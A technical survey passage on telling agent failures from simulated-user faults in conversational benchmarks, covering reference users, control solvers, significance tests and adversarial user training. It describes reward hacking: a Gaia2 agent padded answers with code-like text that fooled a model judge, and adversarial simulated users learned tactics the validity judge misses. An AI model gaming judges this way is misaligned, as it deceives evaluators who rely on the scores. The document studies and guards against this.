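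In the replication test, each simulator wrote the user's next reply at every point in 89 recorded sessions, and a model judge rated how closely it resembled the real one. The SWE-WhatIf user scored 53.2 out of 100. The SWE-Together user scored 51.3, even though it had the real messages in its prompt. When the simulators had to write three replies in a row, the SWE-WhatIf user's score fell to 44.9 and the SWE-Together user's to 40.4.

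The adaptation test is more relevant to attribution. Kim, Wu and Kim instructed one agent to repeat the actions that the real person had objected to and another to avoid them. With a faithful user, the agent that avoids them should do better. They scored each replay as

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

counting only messages after the opening request. An agent that meets 80% of the goals but needs nine messages, where the real person sent four, scores 0.8 × 5/10 = 0.4.

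With the SWE-WhatIf user, the better-behaved agent won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With the SWE-Together user, it won 55.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. When the agent left the recorded path, the SWE-Together user usually had no fitting message, so it accepted the work or told the agent to continue. In 96.1% of replays, it did this at least once at a point where the real person had stepped in. A reference user that responds similarly to good and bad agents is little help in deciding whether an agent was at fault.

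The SWE-WhatIf user has faults of its own. In 52.2% of replays, it asked for extra work that the real person never requested, such as running the checks again. It also reacts only to things it has evidence for in the recording, so it would ignore a kind of mistake that the recorded agent never made.

### Replaying a person's manner

Kantharuban and Mueller's method, CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings), condenses a finished conversation into instructions about the person's behaviour and style. A language model then attempts the same task with the same agent, following these instructions instead of using the person's messages as a script.

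They replayed 483 human conversations and checked whether each replay ended in the same result as the original. The macro-F1 for agreement, averaged over successes and failures, was 0.46, 0.57 or 0.62, depending on which model played the user. If the replay results were unrelated to the originals, the score would be a little under 0.5. The benchmark's standard simulated user, which had no information about the original person, scored 0.50, 0.56 and 0.56 with the same three models.

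Copying someone's manner is therefore weak evidence of whether their episode would succeed. Some of the disagreement must come from the agent, since the same person could repeat the task and get a different result. The agreement may also be slightly overstated, because CUE builds its instructions from the whole conversation and they could contain traces of how it ended.

### Choosing a reference user

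A reference user should adapt to the agent while following rules that the evaluator can inspect. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) give the simulated user a list of questions and answers. A model checks whether the agent's question matches one on the list. If it does, the model gives the listed answer in natural language. If not, it deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". The researchers read 312 of the simulated user's replies and found four wrong.

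In *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model reads the agent's reply, fixed rules determine the user's next move (such as correcting the agent or supplying a missing fact), and another model writes the message. Two agents that make the same mistake in different words should therefore get the same response.

When people are the reference for a simulated user's realism, the result depends on which people take part. On the 18 shop tasks that Seshadri and colleagues selected, GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. An evaluator who recruited only one of these groups would reach a different conclusion about the same simulated user than one who recruited only the other.

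Repeating tasks with people is also slow and expensive. Seshadri and colleagues expected four tasks to take 35 to 40 minutes, so eight repeats of one task would take well over an hour. Each repeat would also need a new participant, because someone who has already done the task knows what the agent will ask. An episode of τ²-Bench with gpt-4.1 in both roles cost Barres and colleagues about 15 cents, so eight repeats with each of two simulated users would cost less than $2.50. A practical compromise is to use a model as the reference user and have people repeat a small sample of the tasks.

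### How many repeats are enough

One rerun can succeed by luck, so Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, measures how far a change shifts the distribution of outcomes.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 1 of 8 repeats with the suspect user and 7 of 8 with the reference user. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the user made no difference, the eight successes could fall anywhere among the 16 episodes, and there are C(16, 8) = 12,870 ways to place them. The number of ways to put exactly one with the suspect user is

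C(8, 1) × C(8, 7) = 64

Another 64 arrangements put exactly one success with the reference user, and two more put all eight successes with the same user. With the first 64, that makes 130, so the two-sided p-value is 130/12,870, or about 0.01. If the results are 3 of 8 and 5 of 8, the same calculation gives 7,970/12,870, or about 0.62.

| Successes with suspect user | Successes with reference user | Two-sided p |
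|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.03 |
| 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.62 |
| 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.01 |

A single repeat with each user provides almost no evidence of a difference between them. Even if the agent succeeds every time with one user and fails every time with the other, it takes four repeats with each for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. A smaller difference, such as 3 successes in 8 repeats with one user and 5 in 8 with the other, doesn't show that the users are equivalent. If those were the true success rates, an evaluator would need between 60 and 70 repeats with each user to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

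The success rates also give a minimum for the share of failures that the reference user would have prevented:

(success rate with reference − success rate with suspect) / (1 − success rate with suspect)

For 7 of 8 and 1 of 8, this is 0.75/0.875, or 86%. For 5 of 8 and 3 of 8, it is 40%. Both figures are very uncertain because there are so few repeats.

The failure that prompted the investigation shouldn't count among the repeats. The evaluator chose the task because the agent had failed it, so the next attempt is likely to go better with any user, including the original one. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the hardest tasks were ones that GPT-4o had failed in all five runs with the simulated user, and it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at them with American participants. Five more runs with the simulated user would probably have shown some of that improvement. This selection effect doesn't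 explain why GPT-4o did worse with people, at 39.0%, on tasks where its success rate with the simulated user was 60%.

An evaluator who tests 100 failures separately at the 0.05 threshold could wrongly blame the user for up to about five of them. To measure only the user's average effect, an evaluator can spread the repeats over many tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. Comparing two users with one agent should take a similar number of runs, and a ten-point difference would take far fewer.

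### What happens when only the user changes

Several studies have kept the agent fixed and changed the model that plays the user. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the agent GLM-4.5-Air attempted each τ²-Bench shop task four times with each user model. It succeeded 57.0% of the time when Sonnet 4 played the user and 80.7% when Sonnet 5 did.

| Source | Agent | Users compared | Lowest and highest success rate |
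|---|---|---|---|
| *Rufus-Air*, retail | GLM-4.5-Air | 3 | 57.0% and 80.7% |
| Jain and Sandhu, four domains | GPT-5.5 | 7 | 64.4% and 79.6% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, retail | GPT-4o | 4 | 67.0% and 75.9% |
| Chen, Trivedi and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 39.2% and 44.5% |

One simulated user, GPT-5.4-mini, accounts for half of the range in the agent's average results that Jain and Sandhu found. The agent averaged 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini, which was also the least faithful to its instructions, and between 72.0% and 79.6% with the other six users.

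Seshadri and colleagues ran each user three times. The nine-point gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 has a 95% interval of about 1 to 17 points, and it is the widest of six possible comparisons, so the true gap is probably smaller. They add that they can't tell whether a newer model does better because it is more capable or because it saw the tasks in training.

The range in *AppWorld-UL* is narrow enough to be mostly chance, since a success rate near 42% on 516 tasks has a margin of error of about four points. Limiting the user to prepared answers may have kept the range narrow, but the agents, tasks and users differ so much between these studies that comparing them gives only weak evidence of this. *BizAgentBench* (2026) also reports a small range, with one agent and three runs for each simulated user.

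A simulated user's errors can depend on its instructions as well as its model. In *BizAgentBench*, the simulated user broke the turn-taking rules on 4 of 50 tasks, such as by approving several things at once. It broke them on none when its prompt spelled out the order of its actions. This difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.12), but a revised prompt is easy to try before changing the model.

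These score differences don't show which user was at fault. In *Rufus-Air*, agents scored highest with Sonnet 5 as the simulated user in all twelve combinations of agent and domain. Sonnet 5 may have followed its instructions better or made the agent's work easier. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) points out that changing the simulator changes several properties of the conversation at once. Its experiments therefore keep one simulator and vary only how much of the user's information reaches the agent.

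### Removing the user

Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench in a no-user mode. The agent receives a ticket that describes the problem and the criteria for success, and it controls all the tools, including those on the customer's simulated phone.

Without a user, gpt-4.1 succeeded about 18 percentage points more often and o4-mini about 25. The advantage was 30 to 40 points on tasks that needed few actions, but less than 20 on the longest ones, where the agents often failed even by themselves.

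The simulated user can't be blamed for all of this difference, because removing the user also removes the agent's work of asking questions, interpreting vague answers and guiding someone through the steps. The ticket also states the criteria for success, which the agent would otherwise have to work out. The simulated user made critical errors in about 6% of the 50 hand-labelled telecom conversations. Even if each of those errors had caused an otherwise successful episode to fail, they would explain only about a third of gpt-4.1's 18-point difference. With a sample this small, though, the true error rate could be as high as 16%.

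*AppWorld-UL* shows even more clearly that success without a user doesn't prove the user was at fault. When Chen, Trivedi and colleagues put everything the user knew into the agent's prompt, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 41.8% to 78.1%. (The lower figure comes from a slightly stricter score, which also requires the agent to have asked every necessary question.) Only 1.3% of the user's replies had been wrong, so most of the gain must have come from the agent no longer having to recognise what it didn't know and ask about it. When the user instead refused to provide any information, the agent succeeded on only 12.8% of tasks, so a user who withholds what the agent needs can make most episodes fail, however well the agent asks.

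Failure in no-user mode is easier to interpret. If an agent repeatedly fails when it has all the information and tools, the user can't be the only cause, and the evaluator should examine the agent and the answer key. Barres and colleagues also gave the agent the correct sequence of tool calls while leaving the user in place, and both models did better than in the ordinary mode. If an agent fails even with that plan, poor reasoning about the solution is an unlikely cause, so the evaluator can concentrate on the conversation between agent and user.

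### When the reference user makes the task easier

The main objection to changing the user is that the new one may help too much. If the reference customer gives the order number, the colour and the second item in its first message, an agent that never asks questions will succeed. The original customer will then appear to have caused the failure, even though it was following its instructions to wait for the agent to ask.

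Jain and Sandhu's results show that choosing the reference user by the agent's success rate can favor a less faithful one. GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 77.9% with Qwen3.6-35B as the user and 73.7% with Gemma-31B, although Qwen3.6-35B followed all its instructions in only 61.2% of episodes, compared with 84.5% for Gemma-31B.

The best reply is to check the reference user by the same rules that raised suspicion about the original user. Suppose a check of the eight reference episodes finds that the user gave information away early in three of the seven successes. Without those three, the comparison is 4 of 5 against 1 of 8, and p rises from 0.01 to 0.03. If a fourth success is also flawed, it is 3 of 4 against 1 of 8, and p is 0.07. The evaluator should also check the reference user's failed episodes, and preferably run new reference episodes until eight are clean. All of the suspect user's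 episodes should stay in, because the experiment is testing the effect of that user's faults.

This check catches only breaches of the rules. Two users can both follow their instructions while one describes its problem much more clearly, and the agent may need that clarity to succeed. The comparison is harder when the suspect user is an adversary, because a cooperative reference user lacks the adversary's fair tactics as well as its faults. A better reference in that case is the same adversary with the fault repaired. For example, it would still withhold the order number until the agent asked, but it would then give the right one.

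## Running other agents against the same user

An evaluator can also keep the suspect user and replace the agent with another, called a control solver. The user's model and instructions stay the same, including any tactics an adversarial user has learned, and so do the task, the tools and the verifier. If the control solver succeeds fairly, a competent agent can complete the task with that user.

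The test measures how the user usually behaves, so the result may not apply to the failed episode. A simulated customer that gives the wrong order number in one conversation out of five will probably give the control solver the right one. The evaluator has to check whether the user repeated the suspect behaviour. If it didn't, the solver can take over the failed conversation just after the suspect message, although it then inherits everything the first agent had already done.

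### Choosing the solvers

| Solver | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, several more attempts | This agent can win with this user | Why it fails so often |
| A stronger model | At least one agent can win with this user | Whether a weaker agent should have managed it |
| Models from several developers | The same, with less risk that all of them share a weakness | The same |
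| A solver given the private instructions | An agent that knows what the customer wants can do the task | Whether the user would have told it |
| A solver given the correct tool calls | The database, tools and verifier work | Everything about the user |

Rerunning the same agent needs no new set-up, but it can't expose a habit that appears in every attempt, such as never reminding customers to list every item. A different model may give that reminder, and it needn't be stronger overall to be useful.

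A solver that has the answer would exchange the lamp and the kettle in order 41 and score 1, even if the customer had asked for order 14 throughout. Its success proves that the environment works, but doesn't rule out that the simulated user made the task impossible for agents without the answer.

Giving a solver the user's private instructions has the same drawback, unless the evaluator restricts how the solver uses them. The evaluator could let it use them to decide what to ask, but require it to act only on what the user then says. If the solver succeeded under that rule, this would show that the user provides every necessary detail to an agent that asks the right questions. Somebody would have to compare the solver's tool calls with the user's messages, because a solver that already has the order number can easily use it without asking.

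### One success and many failures

One legitimate success shows that the task can be won with this user. Failures are much weaker evidence. If a solver succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails all n of them is

(1 − p)^n

A solver with a 10% chance of success fails eight attempts in a row 43% of the time.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of eight straight failures | Attempts needed to bring the chance of failing them all below 5% |
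|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 59 |
| 10% | 43% | 29 |
| 20% | 17% | 14 |
| 30% | 6% | 9 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 5 |

Eight failures in eight attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 31%. At the 15 cents an episode that Barres and colleagues paid, 29 attempts would cost less than $5. The evaluator can stop at the first legitimate success, so winnable tasks will usually cost less.

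A success needs checking before it counts, because the solver may have exploited a flaw in the verifier. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) saw this when they trained an agent on rewards from the verifier for *Gaia2*, a benchmark in which agents operate a simulated smartphone. The agent learned to fill its final message with code-like text that contained no answer, and the model judging the message accepted it. They stopped this by adding a check on the message's style.

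A solver may also succeed by luck. If the account has two credit cards and the user never says which to charge, a solver that guesses will pass about half the time. To rule this out, the evaluator can check that each detail in the solver's tool calls came from the policy, a tool result or something the user said.

### What StressSim's users left winnable

The pass@4 figures for StressSim serve as a control test in which the agent itself is the solver. Sharma and colleagues collected five valid conversations for each of 50 shop tasks. Against users tuned to defeat it, gemini-3.8-flash had a pass^4 of only 0.100 but a pass@4 of 0.668. If every task yielded its five conversations, these figures and the average success rate of 0.384 imply that the agent solved between 34 and 36 of the tasks at least once. The same arithmetic gives 40 or 41 tasks with the ordinary user. The agent therefore failed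 every attempt at four to seven more tasks with the tuned users, but they lowered its success rate mostly by making it inconsistent.

The 14 to 16 tasks that it never won may still be fair. An agent with a 10% chance of winning a task loses five attempts in a row 59% of the time, and nine or ten tasks were never won even with the ordinary user. All the agents ran at low reasoning effort, so the same model at higher reasoning effort would be an obvious control solver for these tasks.

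When Sharma and colleagues doubled the search from 20 trial conversations per task to 40, pass^4 didn't change, but pass@4 fell from 0.668 to 0.568. The longer search may have found harder but fair tactics, or faults that the validity judge doesn't detect. Control solvers could help determine which, but the judge can't, because it accepted every first attempt at both search lengths.

Sharma and colleagues come close to running that test when they set users tuned against one agent on another.

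| Agent | Users tuned against | Average success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.8-flash | no agent (ordinary user) | 0.588 | 0.788 | 0.320 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.456 | 0.668 | 0.184 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | itself | 0.384 | 0.668 | 0.100 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | no agent (ordinary user) | 0.480 | 0.704 | 0.296 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.488 | 0.736 | 0.264 |
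| gpt-5.6-sol | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.524 | 0.696 | 0.304 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | itself | 0.332 | 0.632 | 0.112 |

The users tuned against gemini-3.8-flash lowered that agent's average success rate by about 20 percentage points but did not lower gpt-5.6-sol's. If these users had given false order numbers or withheld necessary details, both agents should have done worse. Most of the drop therefore looks like a weakness of gemini-3.8-flash, especially since gpt-5.6-sol had the lower success rate with the ordinary user.

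Sharma and colleagues conclude that effective tactics are largely specific to one agent. With only 50 tasks, though, the comparison could miss a loss of several points. The figures are averages, so they don't show whether gpt-5.6-sol won the particular tasks that gemini-3.8-flash always lost. An evaluator needs the results for each task to attribute individual failures.

In these experiments, the simulated users tuned against gpt-5.6-sol were run only with that agent. Its pass@4 was 0.632, so most of their tasks could be completed, but this score doesn't explain why it failed the rest.

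A simulated user that lowers every agent's score may still be fair. One of the study's hand-written difficult users asks for services the agent can't provide. On the Cambridge booking tasks, this user cut the three agents' pass^4 from 0.532, 0.820 and 0.916 to 0.044, 0.208 and 0.160. But their pass@4 with the same user was 0.820, 0.952 and 0.960, so each agent could pass most of the tasks that it couldn't pass reliably.

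### Solvability checks in training environments

Developers who build tasks for training agents also need to know which tasks can be solved. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the checks on its terminal tasks, in which an agent operates a computer by typing commands. Each task came with an oracle script, which carries out the reference solution. The oracle script had to receive full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to receive no reward.

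Reflection AI calls the oracle check necessary but not sufficient. The script may not follow the routes a real agent would take, and it can hide basic problems with the environment. The company therefore also ran live agents and discarded any task that a strong model did not solve within a set number of attempts. It acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible. A judge then checked the successful runs for cheating and for environment faults such as missing tools.

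Discarding unsolved tasks is reasonable in training, because an agent learns little from a task it never completes. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives a task-writing model no difficulty reward when all of the solver's attempts fail. But when the goal is to tell agent errors from simulated-user faults, this rule would discard every failure that today's agents have in common, including the ones a developer most needs to know about.

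About 59% of Reflection AI's general tool-use tasks involve several user messages, with a script or a model playing the user. The developers checked that the simulated user could never reveal the expected answer and, where a reference solution existed, that replaying it earned full reward. These checks protect against a user that gives away the answer and a broken verifier, but a user that withholds a necessary detail would pass both.

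One of Reflection AI's filters for maths and science questions dropped those on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because their reference answers were more likely to be wrong. The same filter would work well for dialogues. If a weaker agent keeps beating a stronger one with the same simulated customer, the evaluator should check the answer key first.

Froger and colleagues check the verifier in two ways, neither of which concerns the user. First, they submit the correct (oracle) actions for a task, along with altered versions that should pass or fail, and compare the verdicts with what they expected. They note that this catches only behaviour they anticipated, and that the altered versions may not resemble anything a real agent would do. So they also compared the verifier with 450 runs that people had labelled, and it agreed on 98%.

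Oracle checks can also miss problems with length limits. *VeriWorld* (2026), which presents a set of tasks in simulated 3D spaces, states that its checks certify that a solution exists, but not that an agent can finish within the permitted number of steps. Similarly, a customer who reveals one item at a time could use up a dialogue's turn limit, and a script that never talks to the customer would not detect it.

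### A fixed user that behaves differently

A simulated user can behave differently with different agents even when its instructions stay the same. StressSim's planner reads the whole conversation before choosing the user's next move, and many of its tactics depend on what the agent does. In the office-chair task, the tuned instructions have Mei Davis hesitate once if the agent asks for confirmation and correct the agent if it makes a wrong assumption, so she won't correct an agent that makes none.

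A solver can therefore succeed because it never triggered the fault. In the airline episode from *PIPA*, the traveller invented reservation numbers only after the agent insisted on having one. A solver that found the booking some other way would succeed without encountering the invented numbers. Its success would show that the failure was avoidable, but the simulated user would still need fixing, because insisting on a reservation number is hardly misconduct.

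A fully scripted user removes this problem but creates another. *Gaia2* fixes the later user messages and events in advance, so they may make no sense if the agent has done something unexpected. Where the correct actions are available, *Gaia2* starts the next turn only if the agent completed the previous one correctly. An agent that fails an early turn therefore never sees the later ones.

### When the solvers share a weakness

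The formula for repeated failure assumes that attempts are independent. Models trained on similar data may misread the same message in the same way, and then extra attempts add almost nothing. Suppose that in 10% of failed episodes the user made success impossible, in another 10% the solvers share a weakness that always defeats them, and in the rest a solver wins half its attempts. After eight failures, the probability that the user made success impossible is

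0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5^8) ≈ 0.49

No number of further failures can raise it above 0.5.

*Gaia2* has an example of a weakness shared by several agents. On its time-limited tasks, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, Grok-4 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B all scored 0.0% over three runs. Other models solved a few of the tasks, and GPT-5 scored 34.4% when the clock stopped while it was thinking, so it had failed because it was too slow. An evaluator who ran only the three models that scored zero might have concluded that the tasks were impossible.

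Using models from different developers reduces the risk. Reflection AI did something similar for its office-work tasks. Models from one family had written and judged the tasks, so a model from another family voted on the accepted ones and kept only about 42%. It probably found defects that the first family had missed, although a second vote by the first family might have rejected many of the same tasks.

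A person can take the agent's place on the few tasks that every model fails, with the same policy, tools and simulated customer. Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator can solve every *Gaia2* task, whereas the best model they tested averaged 42.1%. The person can also explain what was missing from the conversation, which is often more useful than another failed attempt.

### Combining the two tests

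The first test repeats the task with a faithful reference user, and the second runs control solvers against the suspect user. The table combines their results. Its examples are variations on the customer who wants to exchange a lamp and a kettle from order 41. The shop accepts only one exchange per order.

| | A control solver wins with the suspect user | No control solver wins with the suspect user |
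|---|---|---|
| The agent usually succeeds with the reference user | **Agent and user in combination.** The customer gives number 14, an order with a lamp but no kettle. The agent notices that the kettle is missing and exchanges the lamp anyway. A solver asks about the kettle and gets number 41. | **Probably the user.** The customer gives number 14, and that order contains the same lamp and kettle. The agent asks for the full list and exchanges both items in order 14, as does every solver. |
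| The agent usually fails with the reference user | **The agent.** The customer gives number 41 and mentions only the lamp at first, as instructed. The agent exchanges it without asking for the full list. A solver asks, and exchanges both. | **Undecided.** The customer gives number 14, which contains both items, and the agent doesn't ask for the full list. Each fault is enough to cause failure, but a wrong answer key would give the same test results. |

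When agent and user fail in combination, the failure counts against the agent, but the developer should still repair the user.

The verdict against the user in the top right is based on failures, so the evaluator should read the solvers' transcripts before accepting it. If every solver asked sensible questions and still changed order 14, the wrong order number explains all the failures. This is much stronger evidence against the user than the failure count alone. If the solvers failed in unrelated ways, the task may be hard.

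The undecided case needs a third experiment, in which a control solver works with the reference user. If the solver succeeds, the environment is sound, and the original agent and the suspect user are both faulty. If it keeps failing, the evaluator can replay the correct tool calls. A score of 0 would mean that the environment or the answer key is broken. A score of 1 would show that the tools and verifier work, and the remaining explanations would be that the task is too hard for the solvers or that the reference user is also faulty.

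## Effects on training the adversary and the agent

Repeating a task with other users and other agents is practical for a handful of failures, but a training run can contain tens of thousands of conversations. Developers therefore rely on an automatic reward, which in effect assigns blame for each failure. If blame falls on the wrong party, an adversary learns to cheat, and an agent can learn to avoid correct behaviour.

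### What a reward for failure pays for

If an adversary receives a reward of 1 whenever the agent fails and 0 otherwise, it can get the reward without knowing anything about the agent. It can refuse to identify itself, because the shop's policy forbids the agent to do anything for an unidentified customer. It can also be incoherent, switching between a return and an exchange until the agent's last action no longer matches the goal state. Finding a real weakness in the agent, such as a tendency to forget requests made six messages earlier, takes more work, and even then the agent will sometimes cope.

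Withholding is also effective. In *AppWorld-UL*, refusals alone raised GPT-5.5's failure rate to 87.2% without any search. StressSim's users made gemini-3.8-flash fail 62% of valid shop conversations after a search of 20 conversations per task. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks differ.

The adversary is probably more likely to learn unfair tactics if the agent is learning too. The agent can learn to handle a fair tactic, which then brings the adversary less reward. But training can't teach the agent to help a customer who won't say who they are, so that tactic still brings the same reward.

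### How StressSim searches for difficult users

Sharma and colleagues built StressSim's simulated user from three modules, all run on the model gpt-5.4-nano:

- The goal tracker splits the user's goal into sub-goals, such as returning a kettle. As the conversation proceeds, it marks each one as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error.
- The planner reads the goal, the conversation and the tracker's list. It decides what the user will reveal or ask next, in what tone, with what deliberate mistake (if any), and whether to stop.
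- The generator turns that plan into a message without seeing the conversation.

The search changes only the planner's instructions, and it runs separately for each task:

1. A language model writes several versions of the instructions. They may describe tactics but may not contain facts from the task.
2. Each version plays one conversation with the agent and receives a score.
3. The highest-scoring versions with valid conversations become parents. The language model rewrites them after reading their scores, the sub-goals the agent failed, and extracts from the dialogue and the planner's notes.
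4. Each new version plays one conversation, and the best of the old and new versions go on to the next round.

After four rounds, StressSim uses the version with the highest score. For a task with m sub-goals, the score is

R = −(S_1 + … + S_m)/m − β(1 − C)

where S_j is 1 if the agent completed sub-goal j and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the validity judge accepts the conversation and 0 if it doesn't. Counting sub-goals lets the search make progress when a tactic spoils only part of the task. The constant β sets the penalty for an invalid conversation. At the default of 5, valid conversations score between −1 and 0, and invalid ones between −6 and −5. An adversary that the judge catches cheating therefore does worse than one that did the agent no harm.

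This search caused the drops in pass^4 reported earlier for the shop (0.320 to 0.100 for gemini-3.8-flash and 0.296 to 0.112 for gpt-5.6-sol). For kimi-k2.6, pass^4 fell from 0.320 to zero. The airline tasks showed a similar drop, from 0.244 to 0.076 for gemini-3.8-flash.

The judge accepted every first attempt by the users tuned against gemini-3.8-flash and gpt-5.6-sol in the shop, but as few as 46% of first attempts by the hand-written difficult users. Only StressSim's users had this judge's verdicts to learn from, so their high acceptance rate may mean that the search made them fairer, or that it made them better at satisfying this judge. A second judge that played no part in the search would help to tell which.

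### How large the penalty must be

Consider a task with a single goal. A fair tactic makes the agent fail 40% of the time, and the judge wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, so its average score is −0.6 − 0.05β. An unfair tactic always makes the agent fail. If the judge misses it in a share m of conversations, its average score is −β(1 − m). The unfair tactic scores higher when

m > 0.95 − 0.6/β

| Penalty β | The unfair tactic wins if the judge misses it more than |
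|---|---|
| 1 | 35% of the time |
| 2 | 65% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 89% |
| without limit | 95% |

The last row shows that no penalty can deter a fault that the judge flags less often than it flags fair behaviour. If the judge misses the unfair tactic 97% of the time, raising β from 5 to 100 increases the tactic's advantage over fair behaviour from 0.7 to 2.6.

The judge's average miss rate is a poor guide to whether a penalty is large enough, because an adversary can specialise in whatever the judge misses most. By the rough estimate given earlier, StressSim's judge missed between 54% and 69% of invalid conversations, which is below the 83% limit for β = 5. But a simulated customer who politely returns the wrong item could escape the penalty almost every time, because the judge isn't given the customer's private instructions. Giving the judge those instructions would help more than increasing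 β.

A large penalty also discourages tactics that are fair but unusual. Suppose a bolder fair tactic makes the agent fail 60% of the time, and the judge wrongly rejects it 10% of the time. The bolder tactic beats the milder one only if the penalty β is below 4.

Sharma and colleagues tested the penalty on the Cambridge booking tasks with kimi-k2.6. Lowering β from 10 to 2 reduced pass^4 from 0.420 to 0.340 and the share of first attempts that the judge accepted from 0.98 to 0.90. They interpret this as a small trade-off between difficulty and validity. But with 50 tasks, the change in acceptance is an increase from one rejection to five, which could easily be chance (p is about 0.20). The lower pass^4 is also hard to interpret. It excludes rejected conversations, but either bolder tactics or more faults that the judge missed would reduce it.

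The published algorithm gives another reason to suspect chance. Each version is used in only one conversation, so its score isn't an average. For any β above 1, every rejected version ranks below every accepted one, and β doesn't change the order within either group. Given the same conversations, β = 2 and β = 10 would select the same versions. The table therefore applies to an adversary that earns its reward over many conversations, as in reinforcement learning.

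In a search like StressSim's, the penalty filters out faulty versions, but a version can get through if the judge misses its fault once. Suppose five of the 20 versions use a fault that the judge misses one time in five. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, and any that does keeps its perfect score because the search never tests it again. Developers could catch most such versions by testing the finalists on several new conversations. Few of them could have survived in the shop, since the judge would have rejected most of their later conversations too. But a fault that the judge almost always misses could have survived unnoticed.

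### Rewarding the gap between two agents

Another way to discourage impossible conversations is to pay the adversary for the difference between two agents:

reward = control solver's success rate − agent's success rate

This difference estimates regret, the amount by which the agent falls short of what was achievable. Dennis and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 in PAIRED, a method in which an adversary designs environments such as mazes. Neither agent can solve a maze with no way out, so the adversary earns no reward for designing one. For the same reason, a simulated user that refuses to identify itself earns no reward, even without a validity judge.

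| Tactic | Agent succeeds | Solver succeeds | Reward for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises one item at a time, as instructed | 60% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Identifies itself to nobody | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Identifies itself only to the solver | 0% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Won't say which of two cards to charge; the agent keeps asking and the solver guesses | 0% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

An adversary could game this reward too. With these invented figures, a user that favours the solver gets three times the reward of a fair one. The user doesn't need to be told which agent it is talking to, because models have recognisable styles and training would reinforce any habit of being more helpful to one style than the other. A judge that reads one conversation at a time would probably miss this, as it would the favouritism that Zhou and colleagues planted. An evaluator can compare what the user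 disclosed to each agent, or have a separate model rewrite both agents' messages in the same style before the user sees them.

In the last row, the user increases regret by withholding a detail, because the solver guesses more recklessly than the agent. The earlier check for lucky guesses would prevent this. The solver also must not have the private instructions, because the user could then produce the most regret by withholding everything from both the solver and the agent.

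Regret roughly doubles the number of conversations, and it gives no reward for a fair tactic that defeats both agents. It works best alongside a validity judge, which can catch some of the unfair behaviour that regret rewards. Regret also catches faults that the judge misses, provided they affect both agents.

### Validity checks in other training systems

Acikgoz and colleagues check validity mostly with code. Their system, Tool-R0, trains a generator, which writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct tool call, and a solver, which tries to find that call. It has no simulated user or conversation. The generator earns a difficulty reward of 1 when the solver succeeds in between 25% and 75% of eight attempts. The reward falls to 0.58 for one success, 0.11 for eight and zero for none.

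The generator also earns 0.4 if the correct call uses a tool on the menu, 0.4 if the call has all its required arguments, and 0.2 if their values appear in the request. A similar check would be useful in dialogues, where code could confirm that every value in the correct tool calls appears in a user message or a tool result. This would catch many cases where the simulated user withheld information and a judge might not notice.

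These checks add to the generator's reward, but a task that fails one can still earn the rest. A request that leaves out a value, so that the solver has to guess and is right half the time, earns 0.8 for validity and 1 for difficulty. A complete request that the solver always gets right earns 1 for validity and 0.11 for difficulty. The vaguer request therefore gets a higher reward, unless the solver's own rating of the task's coherence, worth up to another point, makes up the difference. Acikgoz and colleagues later discard tasks on which the solver's answers are inconsistent, which should remove many of these. Making the total reward zero when a value is missing would remove the incentive to generate them.

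*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's failures into new training tasks. The proposer, the model that writes the tasks, isn't trained on the agent's failures, so it has no reward to exploit. It carries out a sequence of tool calls in the database, then writes a customer request to match, so each task has at least one working solution. Training on these tasks raised a small model's success rate on the τ²-bench shop tasks from 66.4% to 74.9%, compared with 69.0% after training on general tasks.

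Even when a task has a working solution, the simulated user may ask for the wrong thing. After every 12 batches of attempts, another model reads a sample of the low-scoring ones and looks for recurring weaknesses. Its prompt lists twelve kinds of failure, all of them failures by the agent. If the user gave the wrong order number, the model would probably label the failure as the agent acting on the wrong order, and the proposer would write more tasks with similar orders. Practising on those tasks may not harm the agent, but it wouldn't fix the user. Adding a category for user faults would take almost no extra work, because the model already receives the user's instructions, the correct actions and the full conversation.

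In *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent such as Claude Code reads the conversations and training statistics at regular intervals during training and decides whether a problem comes from the agent, the simulated user, the environment or the training settings. It can then change the user's rules, the rewards or the settings while training continues, though each change is checked first. It can also replace some of the simulated user's language-model replies with ones from fixed rules, which control exactly what the user discloses.

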